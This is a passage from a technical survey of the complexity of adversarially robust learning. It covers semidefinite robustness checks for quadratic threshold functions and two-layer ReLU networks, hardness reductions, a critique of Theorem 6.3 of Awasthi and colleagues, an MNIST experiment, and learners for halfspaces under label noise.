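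This may no longer hold when there are extra constraints on the perturbed input. An image's pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which restricts the adversary to the intersection of a ball and a box. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) notes that maximising quadratics over such intersections is NP-hard in general, though the semidefinite relaxation remains exact under a condition on the dimensions involved. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) establishes polynomial complexity when the number of extra constraints is fixed, but the pixel limits add two constraints per pixel. A check that ignores these limits still gives valid certificates, but it may reject a classifier because of an image whose pixel values fall outside them.

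The Euclidean check also works for the maximum norm. The ball of radius $\delta\sqrt n$ contains the cube of radius δ, and no point in the ball has a coordinate larger than $\delta\sqrt n$ in absolute value, so searching the ball gives $\gamma=\sqrt n$. The semidefinite program with $p=1/60$ has a smaller proved factor only when there are at least 17 variables. For quadratics in ten variables, the factor is 3.16 for the ball and 3.90 for the semidefinite program. For 784 pixels, the factors are 28 and 4.89.

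### Other norms

Between the Euclidean and maximum norms lie the $\ell_q$ norms with $2<q<\infty$, which limit $\sum_i|z_i|^q$ to $\delta^q$. The same relaxation works with the constraint $\sum_i\|u_i\|_2^q\le\delta^q$, which is convex in the matrix $X$ because each term is $X_{ii}^{q/2}$. The coordinate bound becomes $|\hat z_i|\le\|u_i\|_2\sqrt{1+G_i^2}$, so

$$\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^n|\hat z_i|^q\le\delta^q\,\mathbb E\big[(1+G^2)^{q/2}\big],$$

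where $G$ is a standard Gaussian. The dimension has disappeared. By Markov's inequality, the rounded point is too large with probability at most $p/2$ if

$$\gamma=\Big(\frac{2}{p}\,\mathbb E\big[(1+G^2)^{q/2}\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For $q=4$ the expectation is 6, and $p=1/60$ gives γ ≈ 5.2 for any number of variables. So the factor is constant for each fixed $q$ and grows with $n$ only for the maximum norm.

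When $q$ is below 2, the relaxed constraint is no longer convex, so this argument fails. If the adversary can make absolute changes that sum to at most δ ($q=1$), one can still search the Euclidean ball of radius δ, which contains every allowed perturbation. But the absolute changes at a point in that ball can sum to $\delta\sqrt n$, so γ is again $\sqrt n$.

### Degree three and above

Awasthi and colleagues leave PTFs of higher degree as an open problem. They note that known algorithms for approximately maximising polynomials of degree $d$ are mostly for homogeneous ones, in which every term has degree exactly $d$. But the polynomial $-y\,f(x+z)$ generally has terms of every degree up to $d$, including the constant $-y\,f(x)$, which is negative when the example is correctly classified.

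A standard way to make any polynomial homogeneous is to multiply its lower-degree terms by powers of an extra variable $z_0$, which is meant to equal 1. But an algorithm for homogeneous polynomials may set $z_0$ to another value. For example, $g(z)=\tfrac12z^4-1$ is never above $-\tfrac12$ on $|z|\le1$, but its homogeneous version $\tfrac12z^4-z_0^4$ reaches $+\tfrac12$ at $z=1$, $z_0=0$. Setting $z_0$ to zero removes the constant term, which was the margin by which the classifier was right. In the quadratic case, the constraint $\|u_0\|_2=1$ and the choice $\hat z_0=1$ prevent this.

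The rounding is also a problem for cubics. It works for quadratics because a Gaussian vector can have any means and any positive semidefinite covariance matrix, and these determine the average of every quadratic. The average of a cubic also depends on the averages of triple products $\hat z_i\hat z_j\hat z_k$, which for a Gaussian vector are already fixed by the means and covariances. A relaxation that treats these averages as further unknowns can assign them values that no Gaussian rounding can reproduce. O'Donnell's theorem covers every fixed degree, and for cubics it gives $p=e^{-6}/4$, or about one draw in 1,600, but using it would first require a rounding under which the cubic's average is at least its maximum over the cube.

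## How small the approximation factor can be made

The semidefinite check for quadratic classifiers has a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, and so does the learner that Awasthi and colleagues build on it. They argue that neither factor can be improved much. They are right about the check, since known hardness results almost match $\sqrt{\log n}$. But their proof for the learner fails at one training point, and a semidefinite program can learn quadratic classifiers with a factor of about 3.14 in any number of dimensions. Learning at the full radius is still hard, at least if the learner must never return a non-robust classifier.

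### The limit for the check

In this literature, Quadratic Programming means the ±1 problem from the previous section, maximising $x^\top Ax$ for a symmetric $A$ with a zero diagonal. The problem has hardness factor $h$ if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell matrices whose maximum is below $s$ from matrices whose maximum is above $hs$.

A robustness check with a small enough factor would distinguish the two cases. Consider the classifier $\mathrm{sgn}(x^\top Ax-\delta^2s)$ and a negative example at the origin. If the maximum is below $s$, then $x^\top Ax<\delta^2s$ on the whole cube of radius $\delta$, so the classifier is robust there. If the maximum is above $hs$, scaling the best corner to size $\delta/\sqrt h$ still gives a value above $\delta^2s$, so an error exists within $\delta/\sqrt h$. A check with factor $\gamma\le\sqrt h$, run at radius $\delta/\gamma$, must therefore issue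 a certificate in the first case and return a perturbation in the second. So no polynomial-time check has a factor of $\sqrt h$ or less. The bound is $\sqrt h$ rather than $h$ because a homogeneous quadratic scales with the square of the radius.

Arora and colleagues proved in 2005 that $h$ can be $(\log n)^c$ for some constant $c>0$. With later work by Khot and Safra, the exponent became $1/6-o(1)$, where $o(1)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Minzer and Zheng (2024) raised it to $1-o(1)$ in *Near Optimal Alphabet-Soundness Tradeoff PCPs*. Known algorithms achieve $O(\log n)$, so this result nearly settles the problem.

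All these results start from a labelling game on a graph. Each vertex gets one of $R$ labels, each edge allows only certain pairs, and the aim is to satisfy as many edges as possible. Minzer and Zheng show that it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost every edge can be satisfied from games in which at most a fraction $1/R^{1-\varepsilon}$ can. Random labels satisfy about $1/R$ of the edges, so this fraction cannot be made much smaller. Khot and Safra's exponent here was also 1/6, in place of $1-\varepsilon$. Chan later reached 1/2, but with games too large relative to their number of labels to improve the bound for Quadratic Programming.

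For the check, the exponent in the lower bound on γ is half that for $h$, so it has risen from 1/12 to 1/2, up to the $o(1)$. The remaining gap between this bound and the $\sqrt{\log n}$ factor of the semidefinite check is smaller than any fixed power of $\log n$. The lower bound requires an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, because the reductions take quasi-polynomial time, meaning $n$ raised to a power of $\log n$. They show only that a better check would make every problem in NP solvable in quasi-polynomial time. The gap of order $\log n$ between the relaxation and the true maximum, which Awasthi and colleagues also cite, needs no such assumption but applies only to this relaxation.

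### From checking to learning

The hardness of checking robustness does not make learning hard, because the learner chooses its own classifier and need not choose one that is hard to check. In the reduction above, the only example is negative, and the classifier that outputs −1 everywhere is robust at that example at every radius.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore surround the hard example with others, chosen to leave the learner no choice. They add a variable $z$ and aim for the target

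$$p(x,z)=x^\top Ax-z,$$

which is positive below the surface $z=x^\top Ax$ and negative above it. They rescale $A$ and $s$ so that the non-zero entries and $s$ are large, and set $\delta=1/s$. The training set has three groups of points.

- Six points lie on the $z$-axis, at heights ±1, ±2δ and plus or minus a large number. The points above the origin are negative and those below are positive. They force a non-zero coefficient for $z$, which we can scale to −1, and they keep the coefficient of $z^2$ near zero and the constant term within ±4δ.
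- For each $i$, four points far out along the $x_i$-axis, above and below the surface, keep the coefficients of $x_i^2$ and $x_iz$ near zero.
- For each pair $i,j$, twelve points in the plane of $x_i$ and $x_j$ bound the linear terms and tie the coefficient of $x_ix_j$ to the corresponding entry of $A$.

This makes $6n^2-2n+6$ points, or 586 for $n=10$.

The hard example is the negative point at height 2δ. An adversary with radius δ can lower $z$ to δ and raise $x^\top Ax$ to δ² times the maximum of the Quadratic Programming instance. If that maximum is below $s$, then $x^\top Ax$ stays below $\delta^2s=\delta$ and the label does not change. The height of 2δ allows for a drop of δ in $z$ and a rise of up to δ in $x^\top Ax$.

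If the maximum is above $hs$, an adversary with the smaller radius ηδ can raise $x^\top Ax$ above $\eta^2\delta^2hs=\eta^2h\delta$. When η is at least $\sqrt{2/h}$, the raised value exceeds 2δ and the target fails. If every classifier correct on the sample behaves like the target, a learner with γ below $\sqrt{h/2}$ would therefore have a robust classifier to find only in the first case. This gives Theorem 6.3, by which it is hard to tell samples with a quadratic PTF robust at δ from samples where none is robust at ηδ, for η of order $1/\sqrt h$.

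Theorem 6.1 restates the result for distributions but gives the smaller radius as any $\delta'=o(\sqrt h\,\delta)$, as does Theorem 5.1 in the conference version by Awasthi and colleagues. This condition cannot be right, because it allows $\delta'=0$, where the task is ordinary learning and a linear program solves it, and $\delta'$ above $\delta$, where one sample can belong to both cases. To match Theorem 6.3, $\delta'$ should be at least of order $\delta/\sqrt h$ and at most $\delta$.

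### Where the proof breaks down

One gap in the proof looks repairable. The published lemma only guarantees that the product coefficients lie roughly between a quarter of the corresponding entries of $A$ and twice them. The proof then assumes that the quadratic forms of the coefficient matrix and $A$ have similar maxima, which need not be true. For example, if every off-diagonal entry of $A$ is −1 and $n$ is even, the maximum of $x^\top Ax$ is $n$, but halving the entries within each of two groups of $n/2$ variables raises it to $n^2/4+n/2$. Adding training points further from the origin would keep the coefficients much closer to the entries of $A$.

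The positive point at height −2δ causes the more serious problem. The proof needs this point because without it the learner could lower the constant term and make the hard example easy. For the target to be robust at this point, $x^\top Ax$ must stay above −δ on the cube, so the *minimum* of the Quadratic Programming instance must be above $-s$. The proof cites the bound on the maximum, which does not imply a bound on the minimum.

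A case with three variables shows the failure. Let every off-diagonal entry of $A$ be −50. The maximum of $x^\top Ax$ over ±1 vectors is 100 and the minimum is −300. With $s=101$ and $\delta=1/101$, the target should be robust on every point. But at height −2δ the adversary can move to $x=(\delta,\delta,\delta)$ and $z=-\delta$, where

$$p=-300\,\delta^2+\delta\approx-1.97\,\delta,$$

and the label is wrong.

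The problem stops being hard if we restrict the reduction to matrices $A$ for which the minimum of $x^\top Ax$ is above $-s$. By an inequality of Grothendieck's, used in full below, the semidefinite relaxation of $x^\top Ax$ is at most about 1.79 times the gap between the maximum and the minimum. If both are within $s$ of zero, the relaxation is below $3.6s$, so it distinguishes the two cases whenever $h$ is above 3.6. In every instance that is hard for a large $h$, the minimum is therefore much further below zero than the maximum is above it.

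### A constant factor for the learner

This lopsidedness helps the learner. If the form can decrease a lot inside the cube, every positive example must be far from the boundary to be robust. The learner can then move the boundary toward the positive examples, which gives the negative ones more room and makes them easy to certify. The full argument follows because it contradicts a published theorem and is not in the paper.

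Suppose the quadratic $f$, with matrix $Q$, is robust at δ on the sample. Let $V$ be the largest value of $w^\top Qw$ over the cube of radius δ, and let $-v$ be the smallest. Both $V$ and $v$ are at least zero because the cube contains $w=0$. At an example $x$ with gradient $g=2Qx+q$, let $L=\delta\sum_i|g_i|$, the most the linear part can change the score.

If $x$ is a positive example, then $f(x)+g^\top w+w^\top Qw>0$ for every $w$ in the cube. Averaging this inequality over $w$ and $-w$ removes the linear part and gives $f(x)>v$. Choosing the $w$ that makes the linear part equal to $-L$ gives $f(x)>L-V$. For a negative example, the same steps give $-f(x)>V$ and $-f(x)>L-v$.

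Now subtract $(v-V)/2$ from $f$, and write $D=V+v$. For examples of either label, the new signed score $S$ satisfies

$$S>\frac D2\qquad\text{and}\qquad S>L-\frac D2.$$

For any η between 0 and 1, multiplying the first inequality by $1-\eta$ and the second by η and adding them gives

$$S>\eta L+\Big(\frac12-\eta\Big)D.$$

It remains to bound how far the score can fall in the vector program at radius ηδ, where vectors of length at most ηδ replace the numbers $w_i$. The linear part falls by at most $\eta L$. For the quadratic part, first consider numbers. If $a$ and $b$ are both in the cube of radius δ, then so are their half-sum and half-difference, and

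$$a^\top Qb=\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)^\top Q\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)-\Big(\frac{a-b}2\Big)^\top Q\Big(\frac{a-b}2\Big)\le V+v=D.$$

Grothendieck's inequality says that replacing the numbers in such a two-sided form by vectors raises its maximum by at most a constant factor $K$, which is below 1.79 whatever the size of the matrix. So at radius ηδ the quadratic part falls by at most $K\eta^2D$. The program certifies the shifted classifier at every example if

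$$K\eta^2\le\frac12-\eta,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad\frac1\eta\ge1+\sqrt{1+2K}\approx3.14.$$

The learner does not need to know $f$ or the shift, because the single semidefinite program for the whole training set searches over all quadratics that have certificates, including all choices of the constant term. The program at radius δ/3.14 has a solution whenever some quadratic is robust on the sample at radius δ. It therefore learns quadratic PTFs with γ of about 3.14, in polynomial time under the same mild assumption about margin or bit length as the ellipsoid learner. For 28-by-28 images and a classifier that is perfectly robust at radius 0.3, the guaranteed radius rises from 0.061 to about 0.096, and it no longer falls as the images get larger.

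The shift helps with $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3+1.2$, the robust classifier from the previous section that the program could not certify at the origin. Here $V=3$ and $v=1$, so any negative example in the sample must score below −3. Adding 1 to the classifier does little harm to the negative examples and lowers the program's value at the origin from 0.3 to −0.7, which certifies the classifier there at the full radius.

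This program also distinguishes the two cases of Theorem 6.3 whenever η is below 0.318. If Quadratic Programming is hard for a growing $h$, as the results above indicate, the theorem is false, and no choice of extra training points would make it true. The $\sqrt{\log n}$ factor comes from checking an arbitrary quadratic classifier, although Awasthi and colleagues attribute it to learning robustly in polynomial time.

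### Learning at the full radius

Awasthi and colleagues also prove a result for γ = 1, Theorem 6.7, by a different construction that avoids the problem. Assuming NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell distributions on which some quadratic PTF has zero δ-robust error from distributions on which every quadratic PTF has δ-robust error above ε, for any ε below 1/4. (RP is the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve with errors on one side only.)

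The target is now $z-x^\top Ax$, and the question is whether the maximum of $x^\top Ax$ over ±1 vectors is below a number β. One positive test point at $x=0$ and height $z=\delta^2\beta+\delta$ encodes this question, with no need for a positive point opposite it. The adversary can lower the height to $\delta^2\beta$, so the target is robust at that point if the maximum is below β and is not robust if the maximum is above β.

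The other points come in pairs.

1. Pick a random $x^*$ far from the origin and take the point on the surface above it, at height $x^{*\top}Ax^*$.
2. Move every coordinate by δ, $z$ upward and each $x_i$ in the direction that lowers $x^\top Ax$. Label the result positive.
3. Move every coordinate by δ the opposite way and label the result negative.

The two cubes of radius δ meet at exactly one corner, the surface point. A polynomial that is never negative on one cube and never positive on the other must be zero at that corner. (The adversary's perturbations must be strictly smaller than δ, since otherwise the corner would need both labels.) Each pair gives one exact linear equation for the polynomial's coefficients. With $n=10$, a quadratic in the 11 variables has 78 coefficients, and 77 random corners determine it up to scale. Awasthi and colleagues use more than $(n+1)^2$ pairs, so the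 target is the only quadratic that can be robust on all of them.

To allow for errors, the sample contains $n^3$ copies of the test point and $n^3$ pairs, $3n^3$ examples in all. A classifier that fails on less than a quarter of the sample fails on fewer than $0.75n^3$ examples, so there are at least $n^3/4$ pairs in which it fails on neither example. For $n\ge6$, this is enough to show that the classifier is the target. If the maximum is above β, the target fails on every copy of the test point, which is a third of the sample, so no classifier fails on less than a quarter.

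The construction depends on the cubes touching. At any smaller radius, many quadratics fit through the gap between them. So the theorem does not cover γ = 1.1, and I know of no result that settles the question for factors between 1 and 3.14.

### What kind of learner the hardness rules out

In this construction, a learner can recover $A$ from the training points by solving linear equations, then output $\mathrm{sgn}(z-x^\top Ax)$. This classifier is perfect if the data are robustly realisable, and if they are not, Definition 3.2 lets the learner output anything. Learning in the sense of that definition is therefore easy on these distributions even with γ = 1, although deciding whether the data are robustly realisable is hard.

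The appendix words the result as hardness of *outputting* a robust classifier, but the proof shows hardness of *deciding* whether one exists. In ordinary learning this distinction hardly matters, because one can run the learner and count its errors on the sample. Here, counting robust errors is itself the NP-hard check. Montasser's reading of the paper, that RERM is intractable for quadratic PTFs, needs a similar qualification. With a single copy of the test point, the target minimises the empirical robust error in both cases, so a minimiser is easy to find, but the minimum error is hard to compute.

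Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction in a remark, where they describe the algorithms they rule out as ones that always output a robust classifier or declare failure. A reviewer of their paper objected that the theorem omits this requirement and asked for it to be added. The restriction is fairly reasonable, since a user may well want to know whether the classifier is robust. The semidefinite learner above satisfies it at radius δ/3.14, because every output comes with certificates and an infeasible program proves that no quadratic is robust at δ.

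Two reviewers also pointed out that the hardness result covers only proper learners. An improper learner could return a polynomial of higher degree, for example, which the equations for the coefficients of a quadratic would not constrain. For linear classifiers, even proper learning is easy on realisable data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) showed in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that it becomes hard with label noise.

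### Tasks that are hard for every learner

Any hardness result that also applies to improper learners must concern computation, because *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the perturbation sets. The known examples of computational hardness are tasks constructed to be hard, mostly from cryptography.

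In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) ask a learner to distinguish truly random strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator. The generator works modulo a product of two large primes, and its output looks random to anyone who does not know those primes. One extra coordinate reveals the label, so learning is trivial without an adversary. If an adversary erases that coordinate, the learner must solve the cryptographic problem, and no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than chance. A robust classifier still exists, because the generator has so few outputs that almost every random string is far from all of them.

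It is less clear how robust a *fast* classifier can be on this task. Bubeck and colleagues state that, given the primes, a fast classifier can tolerate the largest possible perturbations. But Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan point out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) that the primes only help to recognise an unaltered output. To handle $c$ flipped bits, the classifier has to try about $n^c$ candidates, so it is efficient only for constant $c$.

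They avoid this by using error-correcting codes. Their positive and negative examples are codewords for $(x,F_k(x))$ and $(x,1-F_k(x))$, again with the label attached as an extra bit. The function $F_k$ looks random to anyone without its key $k$. Someone with the key can decode the string, recompute $F_k(x)$ and determine the label, even after an adversary has flipped an eighth of the bits. A learner without the key has to predict $F_k$, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist, the weakest standard assumption in cryptography. In a second task, based on decoding noisy codewords, an efficient learner can generate new examples of each kind but still cannot classify robustly.

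Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function. They would be very surprised if classifying natural images yielded one, and they take this as a reason for optimism about natural tasks. But they count a task as hard only if one efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, so the converse does not cover tasks that are hard in a weaker sense.

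Gourdeau and colleagues show, without using cryptography, that robust learning can be hard even when ordinary learning is easy. They start from any class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, repeat each input bit $2k+1$ times and append the correct label. The label bit makes ordinary learning easy. An adversary who can flip $k$ bits can flip the label bit but cannot change the majority in any block, so a robust classifier exists. A robust learner could be used to solve the original problem by expanding each training example in the same way and, for a new input, filling in the label bit at random. The result holds whether the classifier's output is compared with the original input's label or the altered input's true label.

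Their other main result depends heavily on that choice of definition. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 when every bit in some chosen set is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no learner, regardless of running time, can learn these robustly from polynomially many uniformly random strings if the adversary may flip more than order $\log n$ bits. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) finds that the number of examples needed is exponential in the number of flips, and extends the bound to every class that contains monotone conjunctions, including linear classifiers on bits.

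The proof uses two conjunctions on separate sets of, say, 40 bits each. A random string satisfies each one with probability $2^{-40}$, so the labels in a sample of any realistic size are almost certainly all 0, and the learner can't tell which conjunction is the true one. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can turn about half of all strings into strings on which the two conjunctions disagree. Under the error-region definition, any classifier must therefore have high robust error for at least one of them. The difficulty disappears under the given-label definition used for γ-approximate learning, because the classifier that always outputs 0 has robust error of only $2^{-40}$.

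## Neural networks and noisy labels

The ellipsoid learner needs the set of robust classifiers to be convex and nonempty. For neural networks, the set is not convex in the weights. If some training labels are wrong, the set may be empty, even for linear classifiers.

### A semidefinite check for two-layer networks

Awasthi and colleagues extend their semidefinite check to networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a network outputs the sign of

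$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^kv_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad \sigma(t)=\max(0,t).$$

Since $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12(t+|t|)$, the quantity that the adversary wants to maximise is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values:

$$-y\,f(x+z)=\ell(z)+\sum_{j\in P}\frac{|v_j|}2\,|\langle w_j,x+z\rangle|-\sum_{j\in N}\frac{|v_j|}2\,|\langle w_j,x+z\rangle|.$$

Here $\ell$ is linear apart from a constant, $P$ contains the hidden units whose output weights favour the wrong label, and $N$ contains the rest. If $P$ were empty, the problem would be a linear program. The units in $P$ make it hard because they add convex terms to a function we want to maximise. Awasthi and colleagues rewrite each of these terms using $|t|=\max_{|s|\le1}st$. This gives each unit in $P$ its own unknown $s_j$, which multiplies the perturbation, so the problem becomes quadratic again.

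The semidefinite program has the same vectors $u_0$ and $u_i$ as the one for quadratics, plus a vector $p_j$ of length at most 1 in place of each $s_j$. For the units in $N$, it uses the number $\langle u_i,u_0\rangle$ in place of $z_i$. A negative value again certifies robustness. Otherwise the algorithm draws a Gaussian vector ζ and sets

$$\hat z_i=\langle u_i,u_0\rangle+\frac1\kappa\langle u_i^\perp,\zeta\rangle,\qquad \hat s_j=\langle p_j,u_0\rangle+\kappa\,\langle p_j^\perp,\zeta\rangle.$$

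The number κ is of order $1/\sqrt{\log k}$. It keeps the $\hat s_j$ close to their allowed range, and dividing by κ in the other formula preserves the average of every product $\hat s_j\hat z_i$. As a result, the perturbation is larger and can reach order $\delta\sqrt{\log k\,\log n}$.

This check has no worst-case factor because of the units in $N$. For each of these units, the program subtracts the absolute value of an average, while the network at the rounded point subtracts the absolute value itself, which is larger on average because of the Gaussian noise. The value at the rounded point can therefore be far below the program's value. Awasthi and colleagues say they can prove a factor under certain regularity conditions on the program's solution, but they find this unsatisfactory and would prefer a condition on the network.

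A network with two inputs and six hidden units shows how badly the program can do:

$$f(x)=|x_1|+|x_2|-|x_1+x_2|+c,\qquad c>0.$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, and $c$ is an output bias. By the triangle inequality, $f$ is at least $c$ everywhere, so a positive example at the origin is robust at every radius. But the program allows $u_1=u_2$, orthogonal to $u_0$, which makes the terms $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ vanish while $|x_1+x_2|$ counts as $2\delta$. The program's value is then $2\delta-c$, so it cannot certify this example once $\delta$ exceeds $c/2$.

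### Why no check has a finite factor in general

A better relaxation would not solve this problem for all networks. Take the NP-hard Max-Cut problem, here the question of whether some split of a graph's $n$ vertices cuts at least $q$ edges. Let $D$ be the largest number of edges at any vertex, and consider the network

$$f(x)=2q-1-\sum_{\text{edges }ij}|x_i-x_j|+D\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma(x_i-1)+\sigma(-x_i-1)\big).$$

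The last sum in $f$ is zero on the cube $|x_i|\le1$ and penalises points outside it. Moving an outside point to the nearest point of the cube lowers the penalty by at least as much as it lowers the sum over edges, so $f$ cannot rise. Therefore $f$ reaches its minimum on the cube. The sum over edges is convex, so it is largest at a corner, where every cut edge contributes 2. If some split cuts $q$ edges, $f$ is −1 or below at the corresponding corner. Otherwise $f$ is at least 1 everywhere.

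Suppose we label the origin positive and run a robustness check with δ = 1. Either an error exists within distance 1, or none exists at any distance. A check with any approximation factor, even one that grows exponentially with $n$, would have to distinguish these cases. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time check for two-layer ReLU networks with biases has a finite factor, whereas the factor for quadratic classifiers is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. But this argument concerns the worst-case network, and a trained network could be much easier to check.

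### The 2019 experiment on handwritten digits

Awasthi and colleagues tested their program as an attack on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Their network had 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. They compared the program with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and moves back into the cube whenever it leaves. They had trained the network to resist PGD.

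| Perturbation radius | Images | Semidefinite attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 where PGD succeeded | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 where PGD failed | 244 |
| 0.01 | 138 where PGD succeeded | 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 where PGD failed | 45 |

The images in the first two rows were random samples. At radius 0.01, PGD succeeded on only 138 test images. The last row contains the 100 images where PGD failed and the gap between the network's two highest outputs was smallest, which should be the easiest to attack. To save time, the attack tried only to change the prediction to the runner-up digit, so the full method might have found more errors.

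Each program took about 200 seconds on a four-core desktop computer. The 1,338 programs in the table would take about three days, and the full test set of 10,000 images would take 23 days. A learner would have to solve such programs again every time it changed the classifier.

The rounded perturbations had to stay within δ, so Awasthi and colleagues solved the program at a smaller radius, 0.07δ when δ was 0.3 and 0.2δ when δ was 0.01. A certificate from these programs would cover radii of only 0.021 and 0.002. The search radii are about 14 and 5 times the certified radii, compared with a proved factor of 4.89 for quadratics with the same number of pixels. These ratios are not true approximation factors, because the method may find neither an error nor a certificate. The paper reports only successful attacks, not how often the program's value was negative, so it doesn't show how many of the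 remaining 556 images at radius 0.3 were robust even at 0.021.

### Averaging two networks

Suppose a good check did exist for the networks of interest. The ellipsoid method would still fail, because the average of two robust networks need not be robust. Take positive examples at 2 and −2, a negative example at 0, and δ = 0.5. The network

$$f(x)=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)-1=|x|-1$$

is robust on all three. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the two units gives hidden weights of −1 and 1 and computes the same function. But the average of the two weight vectors has both hidden weights equal to 0, so its output is always −1 and it gets both positive examples wrong. No cut can separate this average from the robust networks, since a hyperplane through it either contains both of them or has one on each side. Awasthi and colleagues note that applying their framework directly to networks does not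 lead to a convex constraint set, and leave the learning problem open.

The problem becomes convex again if we fix the hidden weights and learn only the output weights $v$. The hidden layer is then a feature map, and each requirement $y\,f(x+z)>0$ is linear in $v$, so the ellipsoid learner works whenever we have a robustness check that works.

We can also keep the hidden weights free and fix only which units are active. Absorb the size of each $v_j$ into $w_j$, so that the output weights become signs $s_j=\pm1$. Then choose, for every training example, the set $A_i$ of active units, and require each unit to stay active or inactive throughout the example's cube. By the formula for linear classifiers, the constraints are

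$$\langle w_j,x_i\rangle\ge\delta\|w_j\|_1\ \ (j\in A_i),\qquad \langle w_j,x_i\rangle\le-\delta\|w_j\|_1\ \ (j\notin A_i),$$

$$y_i\Big\langle\sum_{j\in A_i}s_jw_j,\,x_i\Big\rangle>\delta\,\Big\|\sum_{j\in A_i}s_jw_j\Big\|_1.$$

These constraints are all convex in the weights, and a solution is robust at the full radius. However, there are up to $2^{mk}$ ways to choose the active sets for $m$ examples and $k$ units. They also exclude useful networks such as $|x|-1$, whose units both switch at the negative example.

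### Random label noise

For linear classifiers, the constraints are convex and the robustness check is exact, but no classifier is robust on all the data if the same input appears with opposite labels. In the mildest noise model, a halfspace $w^*$ that is robust at δ labels every example, and each label then flips independently with probability θ < ½. Even $w^*$ has robust error θ against the noisy labels, so a learner can aim for robust error θ + ε.

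Montasser and colleagues achieve this by minimising a convex loss instead of looking for a point that satisfies every constraint. They assume inputs of norm at most 1 and restrict the weights to dual norm at most 1. The loss depends on the signed score $s=y\langle w,x\rangle$:

$$\phi(s)=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda)(1-s/\delta)&\text{if }s\le\delta,\\ \lambda\,(1-s/\delta)&\text{if }s>\delta.\end{cases}$$

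With λ = 0 this is the hinge loss of support vector machines, which is zero for every score above δ. Label noise makes the hinge loss misleading. Let θ = δ = 0.1, and take an example whose score is 1 on the correct side. Its loss is 0 with the right label and 11 with a flipped label, so the average is 1.1, which is higher than the loss of 1 for the useless classifier $w=0$.

Giving the loss a slope beyond δ cancels this effect. If λ = θ, the average loss of a correctly classified example is $2\theta(1-\theta)$ for every score above δ, because the gain from a high score under the right label exactly offsets the cost under the wrong one. In the example this is 0.18, compared with 0.9 for $w=0$. If the score $z$ with respect to the true label is below δ, the average loss is larger by at least

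$$(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)\Big(1-\frac z\delta\Big).$$

So the minimisers are exactly the halfspaces with a margin of at least δ on almost every example.

An algorithm finds a minimiser only approximately, and this is where some of the radius is lost. An example whose score is just below δ adds almost nothing to the loss, so a nearly optimal $w$ may have many such examples. An example with a score below $(1-c)\delta$ adds at least $c(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)$, so there can be few of those. If the average loss is within $c\varepsilon(1-2\theta)$ of its minimum, the robust error at radius $(1-c)\delta$ is at most θ + ε. Montasser and colleagues prove the result for half the radius and remark that it holds for any constant $c>0$. (Their λ is slightly above θ, but the calculation is simplest when the two are equal. Either way, the learner has to know the noise rate.)

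They minimise the loss with stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent for non-Euclidean norms that uses one new example per step. With λ = θ and the maximum norm, the number of examples is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\log n}{c^2\varepsilon^2\delta^2(1-2\theta)^2}.$$

For 784 pixels, θ = δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 1.7 million examples at half the radius and 42 million at nine tenths of it. (The published count depends on δ in the same way, but it seems to leave out the slope of the loss, which would add another factor of $1/\delta^2$ with the published choice of λ.) The running time is polynomial in 1/δ, whereas the ellipsoid learner's bound depends only on the logarithm of the margin.

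### Arbitrary label noise

Without a model of the noise, the natural benchmark is $\mathrm{opt}_\delta$, the smallest δ-robust error of any halfspace. Matching it exactly is intractable for the maximum norm and for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge2$. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax both the radius and the error, and look for a halfspace $h$ with

$$\mathrm{err}_{(1-c)\delta}(h)\ \le\ (1+a)\,\mathrm{opt}_\delta+\varepsilon.$$

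The method starts from an online learner, an algorithm that receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. On any sequence that some halfspace labels robustly at radius $\delta$, known online learners fail at radius $(1-c)\delta$ at most $M$ times. For the maximum norm, $M$ is $O(\log n/(c^2\delta^2))$ when inputs have norm at most 1.

1. Start with an empty list of examples.
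2. Run the online learner on the list to get a halfspace $w$. Let $T$ be the set of training examples on which $w$ is not robust at radius $(1-c)\delta$.
3. If $T$ is empty, output $w$. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, output $w$. On tails, add a random member of $T$ to the list and go back to step 2. After $M+1$ additions, output the current $w$.

The exact check for linear classifiers finds the set $T$ of examples on which the current halfspace $w$ is not robustly correct. The algorithm adds a random member of $T$, which could mislead the online learner if the example is bad, meaning that the best halfspace also fails on it. But as long as the robust error of $w$ exceeds $(1+a)\,\mathrm{opt}_\delta$, the set $T$ is more than $1+a$ times as large as the set of bad examples, so the added example is good with probability at least $a/2$. The algorithm can't add more than $M$ good examples in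 a row, since each is a mistake for the online learner. It therefore succeeds with probability at least $(a/4)^{M+1}$, and about $(4/a)^{M+1}$ repetitions are enough to find a good halfspace.

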